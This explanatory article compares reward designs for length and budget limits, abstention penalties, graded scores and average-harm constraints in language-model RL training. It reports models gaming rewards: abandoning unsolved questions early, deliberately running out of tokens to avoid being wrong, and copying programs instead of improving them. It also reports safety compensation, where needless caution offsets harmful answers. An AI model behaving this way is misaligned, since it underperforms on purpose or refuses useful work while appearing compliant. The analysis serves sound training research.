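Training normally stops an answer that reaches a maximum length, and an answer cut off before its conclusion gets a low score. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, points out that this can penalise sound reasoning just for being long. The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on AIME 2024, an American school competition. When they left the cut-off answers out of the training updates, the model's score rose from 30% to 36%.

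They also added a penalty that begins before the maximum length. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. With L as the length in tokens, the length term is

- 0 if L ≤ 16,384,
- (16,384 − L)/4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480,
- −1 if L is greater.

With the length penalty, a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order.

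With the ramp, the reward still jumps at the maximum length. A correct answer that ends exactly there scores 0, while one that is cut off just before its conclusion scores −2. Without the ramp, the scores would be 1 and −1, which is the same difference. The ramp works like a safety margin, because it favours shorter answers well before the limit.

### Keeping the cutoff and repairing the training

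Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) kept the plain cutoff in *DLER*, giving a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Earlier attempts to shorten answers this way had made models less accurate, and the researchers traced the drop in accuracy to three problems in the training algorithm.

The first problem was that GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group. If only one answer in 16 passes, it gets a weight of 3.9, compared with 1 for each passing answer when half of them pass. A strict length limit makes such groups more common, so a few lucky answers can dominate an update. Liu and colleagues instead divided by the spread across the whole batch of questions.

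The second problem was that the model stopped trying different lines of reasoning. The algorithm caps how much one update can raise a word's probability. This cap often affected words that begin a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so the researchers raised the cap.

The third problem, described above, was that all the answers to a question sometimes scored the same. At the start of training, all 16 answers scored zero for about half of the questions. Later, all 16 were correct and short enough for nearly 40% of the questions. The researchers discarded both kinds of question and drew new ones.

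Discarding these questions also led the model to use more of the length limit, although its answers became shorter at first. Without this step, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit, because easy questions with short answers dominated training.

The final 7-billion-parameter model wrote 69% fewer tokens on average across five maths benchmarks, down from 7,747 to 2,405, and was slightly more accurate on all five. When Liu and colleagues used the same training method with more elaborate length penalties, the models gave shorter answers but lost some accuracy, or the reverse, and none was clearly better on both. The cutoff also made training faster because the model didn't have to finish overlong answers.

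### Eleven rewards for staying within a budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of such rewards, in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained multi-turn language-model agents in two environments. In AppWorld, an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing Python code that calls simulated apps. In BabyAI, it moves through a grid world described in text.

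Each agent had a budget for one resource, which was steps, app calls, or generated tokens in AppWorld and turns in BabyAI. The prompt stated the total budget, and the agent was told after every turn how much was left. There were eight settings, one for each combination of the four resources and two model sizes (4 and 9 billion parameters). Each agent trained on six different budgets, so it had to adapt to the number in the prompt.

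Before this training, the models often failed to solve tasks within their budget even when told what it was. With 36 steps available in AppWorld, the larger model solved 37% of tasks within the budget and the smaller one 19%.

One of the eleven rewards was 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 otherwise, regardless of spending. The table shows how the other ten differed from this one. Here c is the agent's spending divided by its budget, so c = 1.25 means 25% over budget.

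| Reward | Rule | Solved, c = 1.25 | Unsolved, c = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trunc | stop the run at the budget | run stopped | run stopped |
| Gate | 0 for any run over budget | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 for any run over budget | −1 | −1 |
| Rate | subtract a learned step penalty of up to 1 | 0 at the maximum penalty | −1 at the maximum penalty |
| Linear-Mag | subtract (c − 1)/2 once over budget, up to 0.5 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
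| Sigmoid-Gate | subtract tanh(c − 1) once over budget | 0.755 | −0.245 |
| Exp-Mag | multiply by exp(−2(c − 1)) once over budget | 0.607 | 0 |
| Linear-Cost | subtract c/2 from the start, up to 1 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| Sigmoid | subtract an S-curve that reaches 0.5 at the budget | 0.378 | −0.622 |
| Dual | Linear-Mag plus a learned step penalty of up to 0.5 | 0.375 at the maximum penalty | −0.625 at the maximum penalty |

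Lamb and colleagues note that leading developers already use both step functions and linear penalties. Kimi K3's training used a step function like Gate-Neg, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's used a linear penalty.

The main measure was the share of tasks an agent solved within its budget. For each reward, the next table gives the percentage of tested budgets at which it led to the highest share, the percentage at which it came within two percentage points of the highest, and its average gap to the highest.

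| Reward | Change at the budget | Highest | Within 2 points | Average gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dual | jump | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | jump | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | none | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | kink | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid | none | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exp-Mag | kink | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| Gate-Neg | jump | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
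| Rate | jump | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | run ends | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | kink | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

Sigmoid-Gate most often led to the highest success at a given budget, while Dual, which combines a step with a slope, had the smallest average gap. Gate-Neg generally produced the highest compliance, the share of runs that ended within the budget when nothing forced them to stop.

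The smoothness of the reward at the budget does not explain the ranking. The two rewards with the smallest gaps jump at the budget, while the one with the largest gap has only a kink.

Linear-Mag probably did badly because its penalty is weak. An agent that uses twice its budget to solve a task still earns 0.5, while one that stops within budget without a solution earns nothing. Just past the budget, Sigmoid-Gate's penalty rises twice as fast as Linear-Mag's, and Exp-Mag reduces the reward for a solved task four times as fast.

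Linear-Mag adapts a penalty ramp that raised accuracy in *DAPO*. The original ramp starts before the limit and reaches its full size at the limit. Linear-Mag's ramp starts at the budget and reaches its full size at twice the budget, so it gives the agent no margin before the budget.

Gate and Trunc give the same reward to a run that stays within budget, yet Gate's average gap was less than half of Trunc's. Under Gate, a run that exceeds its budget continues to its end and scores zero. If another run in the group succeeds, the algorithm makes every action in the over-budget run less likely, including those taken after the budget ran out. Under Trunc, those later actions never happen, so the agent can't learn to avoid them.

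This seems to contradict *DLER*, where the cutoff worked well, but the methods and tasks differed. Lamb and colleagues followed *DLER* in removing the division by each group's spread and discarding groups with identical scores, but they did not raise the cap on probability increases as *DLER* did. *DLER* also used a different task, single answers to maths questions. Testing Trunc in AppWorld with the full *DLER* method would show which difference matters.

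### Why a learned step penalty needed a slope

Rate and Dual both adjust a step penalty during training, with a separate Lagrange multiplier for each budget. The penalty rises when more than 5% of runs exceed that budget and falls when fewer do. Dual did much better, possibly because of how the algorithm compares answers within a group.

Suppose four runs all fail and overspend by 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Rate subtracts the same penalty from each, so subtracting the group average cancels it, however large it is. Dual also subtracts 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5, which leaves the four runs with +0.175, +0.125, −0.025 and −0.275 once the average is subtracted. The agent therefore learns to overspend less even before any run has met the budget.

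Gate has the same blind spot and still did well, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another likely cause is that Rate's penalty starts at zero and grows slowly. With the larger model's settings, if half the runs at some budget overspend, each update that includes the budget raises the penalty by 0.027. The penalty needs about 37 such updates to reach 1, out of 120 updates in total. Until then, the agent still earns some reward for solving a task over budget, whereas Gate removes that reward from the first update onward.

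### How the agents adapted

The agents learned to combine more app calls in each step when they had fewer steps. With only 10 steps available, the larger model trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual made about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when it had 32 steps. The model trained only on task success made about one call per step whatever its budget, although its prompt also included advice to combine calls.

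Under Gate and Gate-Neg, the runs that went over budget usually did so by comparatively little, even though neither reward depends on the size of the overrun. An agent that has exceeded its budget under either reward can't earn anything by continuing. The car on the track earned a point for every further metre, so it drove on to the end once it had passed a step penalty.

In AppWorld, the agents did well at budgets they had not trained on, and their improvements carried over to harder tasks and to ASTRA, a separate personal-assistant benchmark. But no reward kept every run within every budget, so enforcing a strict limit still requires a cutoff when the agent is in use.

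Most of the comparison rests on one training run per reward and setting. When Lamb and colleagues repeated two of the rewards in one setting, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by about ten percentage points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few. The differences among the four smallest average gaps are all under one point, so they are too small to establish a ranking given this variation. Linear-Mag's much larger gap is more convincing, and Linear-Mag generally remained behind Sigmoid-Gate in the repeated runs.

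### Penalties that make giving up worthwhile

Gate-Neg probably produces strong compliance and lower success because it makes giving up worthwhile when an agent is unlikely to finish within the budget. An agent that stops with the task unsolved earns 0. If it continues, it has a probability q of solving the task within the budget and otherwise overspends. Under Gate-Neg, continuing earns q − (1 − q) on average, so stopping is better when q is below 50%. Under Gate, continuing earns q, so the agent never gains by giving up. Lamb and colleagues likewise suggest that Gate-Neg may make agents hesitant near the limit.

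Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, designed a reward to counter this incentive. In their system, one model reasons about a question, and a smaller controller model decides at each step whether the first model should, for example, check its work, try another approach or conclude. The controller sees how much of a token budget remains.

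They argue that if the reward penalises only overspending, the controller can avoid the penalty by ending the reasoning on questions it has not yet solved. Their reward therefore also penalises a wrong answer that leaves budget unused. If b is the unused fraction of the budget, which is negative after overspending, the reward is

- 1 + 0.5·min(b, 0) for a correct answer,
- −0.5·|b| for a wrong answer.

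Suppose the controller has used 40% of its budget, and finishing the question would bring the total to 140%. If the reward penalises only overspending, stopping with a wrong answer earns 0, while continuing earns 0.8 for a correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. Stopping is then better when the chance of a correct answer is below 20%. With the full reward, stopping at 40% earns −0.3, which is worse than the −0.2 for continuing and getting the answer wrong.

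A tolerance band of 10% on either side of the budget removes the penalty for small misses. If the formula is otherwise unchanged, the penalty for a wrong answer jumps from 0 to 0.05 at each edge of the band. The full reward also gives the controller a reason to waste tokens. On a question it can't solve, it earns the most reward by keeping the other model reasoning until token use reaches 90% of the budget.

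Xia and colleagues tested the reward on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, then removed the penalty for unused budget and retrained the controller.

| Token budget | Accuracy, full reward | Tokens used | Accuracy, overspending penalty only | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,499 | 29.3% | 3,366 | 31.3% | 3,033 |
| 4,998 | 42.7% | 5,451 | 38.0% | 4,549 |
| 7,498 | 51.3% | 6,711 | 42.7% | 5,463 |
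| 9,997 | 60.0% | 8,200 | 46.7% | 5,550 |
| 12,497 | 58.0% | 10,012 | 42.0% | 5,814 |

Without the penalty for unused budget, the controller stopped at around 5,500 tokens even when its budget was more than twice that. This fits the argument about quitting, although the results don't show how many unsolved questions it abandoned. The test has only 30 questions, with five runs on each, so the gap of 13 points at a budget of 9,997 tokens amounts to 20 runs out of 150.

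### Running out of tokens to avoid being wrong

A penalty for wrong answers can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained models to solve maths problems under a hard limit of about 4,000 tokens. When a model used up its reasoning allowance, the system ended the reasoning and left the remaining tokens for an answer, but the model could still run out before finishing the answer.

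In the basic version, a correct answer earned 1, and both a wrong answer and no answer earned 0. In another version, a wrong answer earned −1. If the model has a probability q of being right, answering then earns 2q − 1 on average, so running out of tokens without answering is better whenever q is below 50%. With a penalty of 0.25, the threshold falls to 20%.

The model learns to do this because each attempt's reward is compared with its group's average. Suppose two of four attempts at a hard problem are wrong and the other two run out of tokens. With the basic reward, all four earn 0 and the model learns nothing. With the penalty, the average is −0.5, so the truncated attempts are 0.5 above average and the wrong ones are 0.5 below. The algorithm therefore makes running out of tokens more likely, although no attempt solved the problem.

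The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 test problems from the collection that the *DAPO* team released. In the last version, the model could also explicitly decline to answer, which earned 0.

| Training reward | Correct | Wrong | Ran out of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 41.4% | 18.9% | 36.1% |
| Wrong answer earns −0.25 | 33.8% | 15.6% | 46.2% |
| Wrong answer earns −1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 58.2% |
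| −1, with the option to decline | 33.4% | 18.2% | 44.8% |

The penalty of 1 almost halved the number of wrong answers, but it also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. The option to decline didn't solve the problem, since the model used it on only 0.6% of questions. Declining earned 0, the same as running out of tokens, so the reward didn't favour it.

Chen and Li also analysed a simplified model of learning in which attempts and skill affect each other. A model that attempts fewer problems gets less practice, so it may never become accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 and one choice of learning speeds, a model with 20% accuracy recovers only if it starts by attempting more than 36% of problems. If it starts at 25%, its attempts fall to zero while its accuracy is still about 31%. Without a penalty, it always recovers.

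Their alternative is to train without the penalty and apply a threshold afterwards. The system scores each answer by how improbable its least likely tokens were under the model, and withholds the answer if the score is too high. The researchers set this cutoff on separate problems so that the system would be expected to submit wrong answers to at most 6.5% of all problems. On the 500 test problems, it submitted correct answers to 33.9% and wrong answers to 7.1%, both better than the results of training with a penalty of 1.

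On a harder set of problems, Omni-MATH, the same approach was much more cautious. It answered 16.7% of problems correctly and 5.8% wrongly, compared with 25.0% and 19.7% for the model trained with the penalty. A user who mainly wants correct answers might prefer the penalised model there, but a separate cutoff lets the operator change the permitted error rate without retraining. The researchers trained each penalised model only once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

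### Scores cut at a pass mark

Some tasks have a natural graded score that a designer turns into a pass or fail. In image localisation, for example, a model draws a box around an object. A common score is the area that the drawn box and the correct box share, divided by the total area they cover. If the boxes are equal squares and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, the score is 0.5. A score of at least 0.9 requires a shift of no more than about 5% of the width.

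If every score above 0.5 counts as a success, reducing a box's shift from a third of the width to 5% doesn't increase the reward. Four boxes that score 0.55, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95 all earn 1, so comparing them gives the model no training signal. If the reward is the score itself, the best box gets +0.25 and the worst gets −0.15 relative to the group's average of 0.7. Raising the pass mark to 0.9 would single out the best box, but a model that never reached 0.9 would always earn 0 and again get no signal.

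In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that a model trained at one threshold can do well at that threshold but poorly at higher ones. They also show that, for scores between 0 and 1, the average score equals the probability of exceeding a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Training on the graded score therefore amounts to training on every threshold at once.

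The paper's own method averages the logarithm of the probability of passing each threshold. Doubling the chance of passing a difficult threshold from 1% to 2% then counts as much as doubling the chance of passing an easy one from 50% to 100%. This gives rare, excellent answers more influence.

The extra weight can matter because a graded reward may still lead to a poor local optimum. In one test, models had to rewrite programs to run faster. Models trained with two standard methods that maximise the average reward ended up copying the original program, probably because copying is safe and most attempted improvements fail. With the new method, the best of 1,024 attempts gave an average speed-up of 7.7 times.

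*Do Math-Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (Fang, Zha and Di, 2025) compared binary and graded rewards on a forecasting task. The models read service alerts from New York's public transport system and predicted how long each disruption would last. The binary reward required a prediction close to the recorded duration, while the graded one gave partial credit within a margin of error.

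The recorded durations were uncertain because the researchers had to infer them from sequences of edited alerts, and this makes a sharp threshold unreliable. Suppose the reward is 1 for a prediction within 5 minutes of the recorded duration and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 38 minutes then gets 1 if the record is 42 minutes and 0 if it is 44. If the reward instead falls linearly from 1 at no error to 0 at an error of 30 minutes, the same change in the record lowers it only from 0.87 to 0.80.

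Fang and colleagues found that training with the binary reward was unstable and made predictions worse. With the graded reward, the share of predictions within five minutes of the record was 35% higher in relative terms than the strongest baseline's. That figure compares the whole method with other forecasters, so it doesn't measure how much the grading alone contributed.

Conventional statistical models still had lower average errors, probably because the graded reward gives no credit outside its margin. A prediction that is two hours off scores the same as one that just misses the margin, so the reward favours making many close predictions over avoiding large mistakes.

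### Limits on average harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues applied the constrained approach from safe robotics to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. The harm score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training maximises average helpfulness while a Lagrange multiplier holds the average harm score below a limit.

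Because the limit applies to the average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones, an effect known as safety compensation. Suppose the limit is zero and a model answers ten questions. Nine answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 10, so the average is 0.1, which is above the limit. If the nine harmless answers become more cautious and the cost of each falls to −2, the average falls to −0.8. The model now meets the limit, although the harmful answer is unchanged and the other nine may have become less useful.

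In the robot benchmarks, costs were never negative, so one episode could not offset another under a cost limit of zero. Here, harmless answers can have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones even when the limit is zero. The multiplier also rewards needless caution. If it equals 1, lowering the cost of an already harmless answer from −1 to −2 earns as much as lowering the cost of a harmful answer from 10 to 9.

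One remedy is to count only costs above zero, which turns the cost into a hinge penalty on each answer. In the example, the nine harmless answers then count as 0 whether their original cost was −1 or −2, so the average is 1 in both cases. Only improving the harmful answer can lower that average. In 2024, Peng, Guo and colleagues developed a method of this kind, Rectified Policy Optimization, which applies the safety limit to each prompt instead of to the average over prompts.

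Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every answer with a positive cost would also prevent compensation, but it would bring back the problems of a step penalty. If all four answers to a dangerous question were harmful, they would all lose the same amount, and subtracting the group average would cancel the penalty. With a hinge penalty of weight 1 and costs of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the least harmful answer would get +3 and the most harmful −3, so the model could learn to give less harmful answers before it had produced a safe one.
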